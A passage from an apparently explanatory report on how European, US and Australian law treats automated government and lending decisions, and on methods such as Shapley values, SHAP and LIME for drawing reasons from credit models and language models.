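The controller must also keep control of the algorithm and its changes, so it can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an authority can't base a decision solely on algorithms "capable of revising by themselves the rules they apply" without the controller's "control and validation".

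This excludes a system that changes its rules without supervision, but only for decisions that rest on the algorithm alone. It doesn't exclude learned models in general, and even a system that proposes changes to its own rules could be lawful if officials approve the changes first.

The other conditions may matter more for language models. If a vendor refuses to disclose how its model works, the model would not be allowed to decide alone. An agent that reads the tenant's letter would process information about her mother's health, and the ban on sensitive data could rule out an automatic decision. A program that receives only her income wouldn't have this problem.

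Some duties remain even when an official takes part in the decision. France's public rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits (2025), notes that the transparency rules also cover algorithms that only help make an individual administrative decision, whether or not they process personal data. On request, the authority must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and the parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation. An authority that uses a points table can meet this requirement with little more than the table itself, but listing the billions of weights in a large language model would not explain the decision.

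University admissions show how French law deals with a mixed process. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes a student union's challenge to a law that limited access to the algorithms universities use to sort applications. The Conseil upheld the law on condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it used an algorithm.

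Some government algorithms only choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International and other organisations challenged one such algorithm, a risk score used by France's national family benefits fund, before the country's highest administrative court (Amnesty International, 2024). The fund scores every recipient to target its checks. A high score alone doesn't stop anyone's payments, so the 2018 conditions for decisions made solely by algorithm don't obviously apply to the score.

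### The EU Court and "pre-determined" criteria

Airlines collect passenger name records, which include a traveller's route and means of payment. An EU directive requires national police units to screen large amounts of this data for possible terrorists and serious criminals, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU's press release on the *Ligue des droits humains* case. The units may compare the records with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria". One such criterion could be a last-minute ticket, bought in cash, on a route that drug traffickers often use.

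The CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')". It described these systems as "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. It added that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and that this could deprive the person of the right to an effective remedy in court under Article 47 of the Charter.

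Lawyers disagree about how much this excludes, partly because the grammar is ambiguous. The words about modifying the process may limit the ban to systems that change themselves, or they may only describe machine learning as the Court understood it, in which case the ban covers every learned model, including those that never change in use.

Janneke Gerards, a legal scholar, calls the passage ambiguous in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023). She takes it to mean that police units may use machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. She also finds the distinction awkward in practice, because a trained model that stays fixed loses its relevance as the world changes, while people easily lose track of how a model works if it keeps updating itself to stay current. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in Verfassungsblog's *Automated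 predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), consider the exact scope of the ban debatable but find it clear that the Court insists on meaningful human intervention.

Others read it more broadly. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria, which would affect how police units develop their rules as well as how they apply them. In a press release, *Court ruling on passenger data*, the politician Breyer says that police may not use any black-box machine learning to assign risk values to passengers. The Court's concern about opacity supports this broader reading, since a neural network is no easier to understand once it has stopped learning.

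Unlike the French decision, the ban applies even though a human must review every match before the police act on it. The Court feared that self-learning systems would make this review pointless, because a reviewer can't check a match that nobody can explain. The review matters because, as Biltgen notes, about five out of six people the automated screening flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches.

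The judgment also requires that, during the administrative procedure, passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though they needn't be allowed to see them. If a passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at stake. This goes further than the CJEU's later ruling on credit scores, which didn't necessarily require disclosure of the algorithm.

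The ban rests on the wording of one directive about air passengers, so a housing office isn't bound by the word "pre-determined". But it has to respect the right to an effective remedy whenever it applies EU law. Górski, writing about credit scoring, cites the judgment as evidence that the Court sees opaque AI as a threat to that right.

### Germany and Austria: no discretion, or discretion settled in advance

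Since January 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion over what to do nor a margin of assessment ("weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A margin of assessment is an area of judgment that courts largely leave to the authority, such as the marking of exams.

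Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, allows public broadcasters to automate their licence fee notices, subject to the same exclusion. The fee is fixed, so software can work out what a household owes.

Under section 35a, neither a fixed rule nor a learned model may refuse the tenant's allowance by itself, because the hardship clause gives officials discretion. Where there is no discretion, the law allows only one correct result, and a fixed rule is the natural way to calculate that result. A learned model that got 98% of cases right would issue unlawful decisions in the other 2%. This gives authorities a practical reason to use rules, but section 35a doesn't require them to. Some German statutes contain vague terms that leave the authority no margin of judgment, because courts fully review how it applies them. A language model could in principle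 apply such a term if another law permitted this.

The section is less of a general principle than it seems. Germany has a separate provision for social benefits, which allows full automation unless there is cause for an official to handle the case, and which doesn't explicitly exclude discretion. German law is also less strict about reasons for automated decisions than for others. Ludwigs and Velling note exceptions from the duties to hear the person and to give reasons. An authority may omit reasons when it uses automatic equipment and the circumstances don't call for them. The lawmakers apparently assumed that such decisions would be simple enough to need no explanation. However, an authority that automates must consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic procedure would otherwise miss.

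Austria may take a different course. A government bill of June 2026 would create a general legal basis for fully automated decisions. The Bundeskanzleramt's *Erläuterungen* (explanatory notes) say that discretion doesn't rule out automation from the start. An authority could decide in advance how it will use its discretion in typical cases and then program those choices. The city might decide, for example, that care costs above €200 a month count as hardship. The notes describe mass procedures as the best candidates, provided the law largely determines the result and few questions of interpretation arise.

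The authority would also need a "determining influence" over the process. Objecting to an automated decision would cancel it, and a human would then make a new one. The bill published by Parlament Österreich would also require authorities that take applications by chatbot to store the whole exchange and give the applicant access to it.

The digital rights group epicenter.works accepts automation for clearly defined, low-risk procedures that follow rules. Its open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, objects that language models work in a fundamentally different way and that the bill doesn't sufficiently reflect this. An annex adds that ministers and other senior authorities could choose by decree which areas to automate, since the bill doesn't exclude fields that are sensitive for fundamental rights. The requirement of a determining influence gives the group a good argument. In 1980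 Austria's Constitutional Court accepted computer-made decisions if the authority had approved the program and the staff who ran it had no discretion. A language model could meet that test to the letter and still leave much undetermined, because the interpretation of "hardship" would be left to the model.

### Italy: a rule built by people

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, came closest to demanding human-written rules. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers ended up in distant provinces while the posts they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues, and nobody could explain why.

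In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State welcomed the use of software for standardised procedures but found that the ministry's algorithm wasn't transparent enough. It said that an algorithm's technical rule is a general administrative rule "built by people and not by the machine", and that the machine only applies it. Courts must be able to review this rule fully. The rule must leave the computer no discretion and provide "a defined solution for all possible cases, even the most improbable".

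Read literally, this describes a rule layer, but the case was about a matching program, and the Council of State didn't have to consider a model trained on data. It also soon changed its position on discretion. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, it saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It required that people be able to learn how the algorithm works, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that a human be able to check, confirm or overturn the result. In 2021, in a dispute over a tender for pacemakers, it distinguished ordinary algorithms, which apply preset rules, from AI that works out new criteria from data.

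Parliament has since passed Law 132 of September 2025, which allows public authorities to use AI only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the decision. Authorities must also ensure that people can find out how the system works and trace how officials used it. An Italian city could therefore let an agent prepare the tenant's file, but an official would have to make the decision. The law does not require that decision to follow a fixed rule.

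### Would a frozen model pass?

A frozen model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, don't change after training. A self-changing model keeps adjusting its weights as new cases come in. Most scoring models and language models are frozen while in use. Their developers may release a new version every few months, but an authority can test it before switching.

| Authority | What it excludes | A frozen learned model |
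|---|---|---|
| Conseil constitutionnel, 2018 | Decisions based solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without validation | Passes if the authority can explain its results in detail |
| CJEU, 2022 | Self-learning systems in the screening of air passengers, even with human review | Passes on the narrow reading, fails on the broad one |
| Section 35a, Germany | Fully automated decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment | Faces the same limits as a fixed rule |
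| Council of State, April 2019 | Rules that a machine has built | Fails on the wording, in a case that didn't involve one |

The French condition that the controller define the rules "in advance" is the hardest to apply. An authority can argue that a frozen scoring model meets it because the weights exist before the application arrives, officials have approved them, and they are the same for everyone. The counterargument is that no official chose the criteria. If the model has learned that people with two jobs and a recent change of address seldom qualify, the authority has adopted this rule without knowing that it exists. This objection applies to a boosted-tree model but largely not to an interpretable one, such as a small logistic regression, which officials can read before they approve it.

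An authority that uses a language model could call its written instructions the rules. The instruction "Waive the limit in cases of hardship" is defined in advance, but it doesn't specify whether €250 a month for a parent's care counts as hardship. The model supplies that part of the rule when it reads the file. Human officials also fill such gaps, but the French conditions are meant for decisions in which no official takes part.

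An agent's behaviour can also change even if its model doesn't. Some agents keep notes on past cases and use them in later ones. If an agent records that care costs "usually don't count" and then follows that note, it has changed the rule it applies, and an authority that never reviewed the note hasn't validated the change. The same problem arises if a vendor replaces the model without changing the product's name. To be safe under the French decision, an authority would have to fix the model version, the instructions and the agent's stored notes, and approve any change to them.

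Depending on its settings, a frozen language model could still allow the tenant's claim on one run and refuse it on the next. None of the four authorities mentions this possibility, but such variation would be hard to defend in court, because a public authority must treat like cases alike and chance isn't a criterion defined in advance. This argument for determinism is stronger than the one private lenders face under the duties to explain. It supports settings that remove chance from the output, but has no bearing on who should write the rules.

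### When the fixed rule is unlawful

Where the law gives officials discretion, they have to use it. English courts call a failure to do so "fettering" discretion, and other countries have similar doctrines. In Germany, for example, a decision is unlawful if the authority had discretion but didn't realise it.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1970). A company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each and applied for an investment grant. The ministry's policy was to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords ruled for the ministry because it had listened to the company, and held that an authority may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

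By that standard, the city may program the €1,800 limit, but not in a way that leaves the tenant's explanation unread. A rule layer that blocks every application above the limit would leave it unread, and the refusal would be unlawful even if the letter stated the rule clearly.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 jobseekers had unlawfully lost their payments between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The decisions were consistent and easy to explain, but they were unlawful because nobody had considered whether to make an exception.

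A rule can also fail because its drafters overlooked a common situation. The UK's Universal Credit system calculates benefits from the wages a person receives in each monthly period. When payday fell on a weekend, some employers paid early, and the system counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. Four single mothers sued because their benefits swung widely as a result. In *R (Johnson) v. Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational not to make an exception for them. The government had missed an entirely predictable case, which contradicts the Italian idea that a rule can provide for even the most improbable one.

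Courts don't require officials to consider every issue afresh in each case, though. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the government's use of a table to decide disability claims. The table gave a result for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience. The Court accepted that an agency can settle general questions once, such as whether jobs exist for people with a given combination of these traits. Officials still had to assess each claimant's abilities at a hearing, and claimants could argue that the table didn't fit their case. The French decision and the Austrian proposal likewise let an authority settle much of its approach beforehand.

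Courts differ on whether a machine can exercise discretion that the law gives to officials. Their answer affects whether the duty to consider individual cases favours language models over rules, since a language model can at least read the tenant's letter and weigh it, which a rule on income can't. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Austria's Constitutional Court took the opposite view in 1987, according to the notes to the Austrian bill. It held that a decision needn't be traceable to a particular person's thinking, provided that the authority actually controls the process.

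Many Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, although the inquiry into its unlawful Robodebt scheme recommended one in 2023 and the government opened a consultation in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, agencies covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make. This rule doesn't entitle anyone to the reasons for a particular decision. People must still request written reasons under older laws, which cover many federal decisions.

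## Drawing reasons from a scoring model

The scoring model gave the $10,000 applicant a score of 490, and the lender has to turn that score into a short list of reasons, such as "card balances" and "late payments", before it can state them. With some models this takes only subtraction, but with others the lender has to run the model many more times on altered versions of the application.

### A points scorecard

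The simplest scoring model is a points scorecard, a table that assigns points to each fact about the applicant, which are then added up. Lenders can write one by hand but usually fit it to data on past loans. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the method. The lender sorts each factor into categories, such as card balances between 50% and 80% of the limit. It then measures how common each category is among borrowers who defaulted, relative to those who repaid, and uses logistic regression to determine how heavily each factor counts. The resulting scorecard is learned from data, but a loan officer can still read it as a one-page table.

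Suppose the lender's scorecard starts everyone at 265 points and adds points for four factors. The $10,000 applicant gets 225 points for these factors, for a total of 490. To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average in a reference group. The commentary on Regulation B describes two such groups: applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, and all applicants.

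| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 40 | 95 | **55** | 105 | 65 |
| Late payments | 60 | 90 | 30 | 140 | **80** |
| Job tenure | 45 | 70 | 25 | 75 | 30 |
| Debt payments | 80 | 100 | 20 | 95 | 15 |
| Total score | 490 | 620 | 130 | 680 | 190 |

The first reason is card use if the lender compares the applicant with people just above the cut-off, but late payments if the comparison is with everyone. The scorecard is deterministic and readable, and the applicant's score is 490 in both cases.

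The results differ because the two groups have different averages. Applicants as a whole average 140 points on late payments, while those who only just passed average 90 because many of them have late payments too. This applicant's late payments are therefore unusual among all applicants, but much less so among those who only just passed. Comparing the applicant with people just above the cut-off is probably more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time, but the commentary accepts both methods.

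In this example, a letter that lists two or more reasons would name the same factors under either method, but in a different order. A real scorecard may have a dozen factors and a letter has room for about four, so the choice of group can determine which factors the applicant learns about. The lender should therefore fix the group in advance, so that it can't pick whichever group gives the less embarrassing reason in each case.

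### Two inputs that interact

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a boosted-tree model in which late payments count for much more when card balances are also high. The lender compares the applicant with someone who scored 620 and differs only in these two factors, and runs the model on all four combinations of the two people's late payments and card balances.

| Card use | Late payments | Score |
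|---|---|---|
| Reference person's | Reference person's | 620 |
| Applicant's | Reference person's | 580 |
| Reference person's | Applicant's | 600 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 490 |

Card use alone lowers the score by 40 and late payments alone lower it by 20, but together they lower it by 130. The remaining 70 points are lost only when both problems are present, so the model itself doesn't assign them to either one.

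The Shapley value is the usual way to divide them. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. The lender starts from the reference person and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order:

- If card use changes first, it lowers the score from 620 to 580, a drop of 40. Late payments then lower it to 490, a drop of 90.
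- If late payments change first, they lower the score from 620 to 600, a drop of 20. Card use then lowers it to 490, a drop of 110.

Each factor's share is its average drop over the two orders. Card use gets (40 + 110) / 2 = 75 and late payments get (90 + 20) / 2 = 55, for a total of 130. Each factor therefore gets its own effect plus half of the 70 points they produce jointly.

The same procedure works for any number of inputs. For an input k out of K inputs, the share is

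share(k) = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the drop in the score when only the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than k, including the empty set. The factorials count how many orders put exactly the inputs in S before k. With two inputs, both weights are one half.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and an input that never changes the result must get nothing. The conditions are sensible, but the equal split of the 70 points is still a convention rather than something the lender discovered in the model.

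The shares also don't show how much the applicant would gain by improving. With the reference person's card use, the applicant's score would rise by 110 points, to 600. With the reference person's record of late payments instead, it would rise by 90, to 580. Neither change alone is enough for the loan. A counterfactual explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would give these increases, while a Shapley explanation gives 75 and 55. Both explanations are true and come from the same four runs of the model.

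### A bank's method

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, turned this into a procedure for denial letters in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They derived the two-input formula from first principles and showed that it is a special case of Baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with one chosen reference point. With K inputs, the method needs 2^K runs of the model, or 1,024 runs for ten inputs and about a million for twenty, which they consider roughly the practical limit.

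The demonstration used simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten inputs. The model was a neural network that refused anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4%. The method attributed 60% of the difference from the reference point to the short time since the applicant's first credit product, and 31% to credit inquiries in the past 12 months.

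The reference point in this demonstration used the 75th percentile of each input and had a 1.6% probability of default. The applicant's probability was 29.4% and needed to fall to 25%. On the method's scale, the logarithm of the odds of default, that is about 7% of the distance to the reference point. The reasons therefore mostly explain why this applicant wasn't an excellent risk, although the lender would have approved a mediocre one. Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference point open. They also discuss using the nearest point at which the lender would approve the loan, but warn that this point would differ for each applicant and could be hard to explain to customers.

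Overlapping inputs can also make the reasons repetitive. A second applicant, with a default probability of 86%, had late payments that appeared in three of the model's inputs. These received 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference, so three of the reasons in a four-reason letter could have been about late payments. When Nair and colleagues treated the three inputs as a single factor, it received 76%. Grouping makes the letter clearer, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together.

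Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's procedure for choosing the reasons in denial letters with Baseline Shapley. They concluded that the rules and purposes of those letters justify some of the procedure's choices, but that its mathematical properties don't settle the rest.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the best-known software for this purpose. It takes the difference between the applicant's result and a baseline, and divides it among the model's inputs. The baseline is an average result, not that of a single reference person. Averaging over all applicants gives much the same comparison as the commentary's method based on all applicants, while averaging over only those who just passed corresponds to its other method. A lender that keeps the software's default settings is also choosing a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

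SHAP also has to estimate what the model would output without a given input. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people. There are two main ways to do this.

Replacement values can come from anyone in the data. This may create combinations that no real person could have, such as a $9,000 card balance, a $2,000 limit and 20% card use. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this mismatch by always replacing those three values together.

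Alternatively, it can take the values from people who resemble the applicant in other respects. This keeps the combinations realistic but can attribute part of the result to a factor the model never uses. If people with short job tenure tend to have more late payments, job tenure may appear among the reasons even though the model ignores it. A US lender that listed job tenure in the letter would be naming a factor it hadn't scored, which the commentary forbids.

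With hundreds of inputs, exact calculation is usually impossible, so some versions of SHAP estimate each input's share of the score from random samples. Two runs can then rank the factors behind the same refusal differently, even though the scoring model is deterministic. The lender can prevent this by using the same random samples in every run, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) instead creates many altered copies of the application, has the real model score them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more. The weights of the simple model serve as the explanation. Nair and colleagues object that this fails when the refused applicant is far from the people who were approved, because a straight line that fits well around the applicant may not fit that far away. For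 example, how the score reacts to small changes around 82% card use is a poor guide to what it would be at 30%.

### Which people just above the cut-off?

A lender that follows the commentary's first method still has to decide which people just above the cut-off to use for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much this choice matters. They generated five sets of 300,000 artificial credit records, trained a boosted-tree model on part of each set and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals per set with Baseline Shapley, comparing each applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 from that group at random in one version and by similarity to the applicant in the other.

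Changing the reference people changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the leading reason depended far more on the choice of reference people than on the model's errors.

One applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The contributions below are on the model's risk scale, so a positive number counts against the applicant.

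| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Average use of credit limit | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card use, balance and limit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of the age of the credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in risk | 1.76 | 1.75 |

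Late payments explain more than the entire difference between the applicant and the random group, and card borrowing doesn't count against the applicant at all in that comparison. Card borrowing becomes the main reason when the applicant is compared with the similar group, who all had late payments too. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was especially large. But everyone in both groups was just above the cut-off, so both groups seem to fit the commentary's description.

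The second reason against the random group, "length of credit history", is also odd. It would look like a mistake in a letter to this applicant, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. But it would be faithful, because the researchers had deliberately made young credit files less risky for people with high card use. A real model could learn a similar pattern from data. US lenders needn't say how a factor counted, so the applicant would have no way of knowing that the history was too long.

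Because the simulation used a known risk formula, it also showed how informative each fact was about the risk of default. For this applicant, late payments were about twice as informative as card borrowing. That doesn't make late payments the correct reason, though, because the letter has to explain what the lender's model scored, not what causes people to default.

### Testing the tools on real credit files

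The largest public test of these tools on credit data comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and Stanford University. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used US credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, about 650,000 in all. They trained two simple models (a logistic regression and a small neural network) on 44 inputs, and two complex models (XGBoost and a larger neural network) on all 652.

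The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five technology companies used their own tools to name four inputs that drove each refusal, and the researchers ran four versions of SHAP and LIME themselves. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests.

In the neighbour test, the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If these inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbours too. In the perturbation test, they improved the four inputs and counted how many refused applicants the model would then approve. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

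| Method of choosing the four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, complex models | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

SHAP did well on the neighbour test, even with the complex models. LIME did little better than chance with those models but performed better with the logistic regression, which makes sense because LIME approximates a model with a straight line.

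Small choices in how the tools used SHAP also mattered. Two of the tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, which mixes inputs that hurt the applicant with inputs that helped. For the worse of the two, 24% of neighbours were approved, compared with 6% for the worst tool that considered only harmful inputs. A lender that made this mistake could cite a long credit history as a reason for refusal even though it had raised the applicant's score.

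A low share of approved neighbours means that the named inputs single out people whom the model tends to refuse. It doesn't prove that those inputs caused the refusals, because people with the same late payments probably have other problems in common. The perturbation test comes closer to testing causes. In that test, even the best tool got only 15% of applicants approved by the complex models. Blattner and Spiess explain that each of several hundred inputs has little effect alone, and that many applicants started far from the cut-off.

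They also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. The suggestions for the logistic regression averaged eight changes and worked for 80% of applicants, while those for XGBoost averaged 62 changes and worked for 36%. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person, which is too many for a letter. US law doesn't require lenders to give this kind of advice.

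The researchers couldn't test the next step, in which lenders translate inputs into phrases such as "too many recent inquiries", because the credit bureau hid the names of some inputs. They also built their models with less care than a lender would. JPMorgan Chase, which has an interest in the outcome, was among the funders. Still, the results are not uniformly favorable to the industry's tools, and given them, it is hard to argue that all explanations of complex models are worthless or that any of the common tools is good enough.

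### When explanations disagree

Blattner and Spiess also counted how many of the four inputs any two tools shared. For the complex models, two SHAP tools that considered only harmful inputs shared 1.8 on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Grouping inputs that describe similar things, such as different measures of late payment, raised the SHAP tools' overlap to 2.3. For the logistic regression, whose weights anyone can look up, the SHAP tools still shared only 2.4 before grouping.

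Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Better software won't remove the problem entirely, because a mathematical proof shows that no method can satisfy certain intuitive requirements at once.

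But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the methods compute different quantities. If one tool compares an applicant with the average person and another with someone who just passed, their answers should differ, as the two shortfalls in the points table do. It is more worrying if the same method gives different answers with the same settings. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent inputs and divide the effects of interactions.

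It is debatable whether lenders need their tools to agree. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) calls consistent reasons vital for denial letters. But Blattner and Spiess point out that the US rules expressly allow different methods, which can lead to different reasons, and that agreeing with a bad tool is no benefit. A lender can reasonably aim to keep its own letters consistent by using one documented method for everyone, without having to match the reasons another lender's software would produce.

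The reasons can also depend on the kind of model used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from different kinds of models on 24 data sets, including only models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Rankings from tree-based models mostly agreed with one another, but much less with those from linear models.

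The models had to match only on the yes-or-no outcome, and two models can refuse the same person because of different facts, just as two underwriters can. Thackshanaramana's term for this, an "explanation lottery", therefore makes the reasons sound more arbitrary than they are. Because the reasons can differ and the law requires those of the model that made the decision, a lender can't explain its boosted-tree model by quoting the weights of a readable regression, even if the two have produced the same outcome for every applicant so far.

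### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders shouldn't use models that need these methods. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

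Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes. She argues that the difference is often small or absent when the inputs are well structured and meaningful, as most credit data are. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

In a 2018 competition, the scoring company FICO asked teams to build a black box model for home equity credit and explain it. Rudin's group submitted an interpretable model instead and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. The data set was small, with about 10,000 records and some two dozen inputs, so a complex model had little extra information to use.

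Blattner and Spiess's results are less favourable to her, although they didn't set out to evaluate interpretable models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. XGBoost reached 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, so the regression would misrank about five more pairs in every hundred. Part of this gap may be because the regression used 44 inputs and XGBoost used 652.

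One company in the study built a model from only 20 inputs, using a method meant to make it more interpretable. The study doesn't identify that model's result, but the lowest AUC of any company's model was 0.844, so the 20-input model lost at most 0.027 compared with XGBoost. A loss of that size would matter to a large lender, but it is much smaller than the logistic regression's loss. Because the method is proprietary, it is unclear how readable the model was.

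In the same study, the complex models generally also had smaller disparities between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. A lender that switched to a simpler model to give clearer reasons might therefore refuse more creditworthy people from minority groups, as well as losing accuracy.

Lenders can also restrict a complex model without making it fully interpretable. Nair and colleagues restricted their neural network so that more late payments or credit inquiries could never lower the predicted risk, and a longer credit history could never raise it. The restricted network reached an AUC of 0.797 on new data, versus 0.787 without the restrictions. The data were simulated and the difference is small, but the restrictions evidently didn't hurt performance. They would also have prevented the letter that cited too long a credit history.

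Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies better to LIME than to Baseline Shapley. LIME builds an imitation of the model, which can be wrong. Baseline Shapley runs the real model on altered applications, so its results are exact when the lender calculates them in full, as are the 75 and 55 points in the earlier example. One can still dispute whether the lender chose a sensible reference person and a sensible way to divide the 70 shared points.

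An interpretable model still requires a choice of reference person, as the points scorecard showed. If its factors interact, it also requires dividing the shared points. Nair and colleagues object to scorecards that sort people into categories, because someone at 79% card use and someone at 81% can get very different points for almost the same behaviour. They don't think a lender can explain such a jump to an applicant. A fixed rule that refuses everyone above 80% has the same flaw.

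Rudin's position is strongest where a short letter has to summarise hundreds of inputs. In the points table, the four factors account for the whole shortfall, so a letter that names all four is complete. With XGBoost and 652 inputs, four accurate reasons can omit most of what lowered the score. Regulation B allows some omissions, but an applicant who fixes all four problems may be refused again.

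Even a lender that accepts Rudin's argument wouldn't need human-written rules. The models she recommends are usually learned from data, and many are as simple as a scorecard.

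## Drawing reasons from a language model that decides

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that collects the $10,000 applicant's credit report, pay slips and bank statements. A language model reads them alongside the lending policy, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and ends with "Refuse: short time in current job". The lender no longer has a score of 490, so it can't use feature attribution to divide the missing points among the inputs.

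The language model also has no fixed list of inputs. A scoring model might use twenty named facts, but the language model reads a file of thousands of words, and any detail in it could have affected the decision, including a payment to a pawn shop or the employer's name. The model works in several steps, so an early misreading may have determined the outcome before it reached a verdict. Unlike a scoring model, it does supply a reason, but it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in the process guarantees that the reason describes what led to the refusal.

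### Why the same file can get two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the next token is the verdict, "Refuse" has a score of 2.0, "Approve" has 1.6, and no other token has a real chance. The model refuses the applicant in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.1.

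Hosted models' outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, even though the software always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why in September 2025. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right as 1,230, because it would round away each 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,240.

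A language model's scores come from a vast number of such sums. The order of addition varies mainly because a provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers. The scores for one applicant's file can therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply when a typical model generates text. The shifts usually make no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, a shift can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

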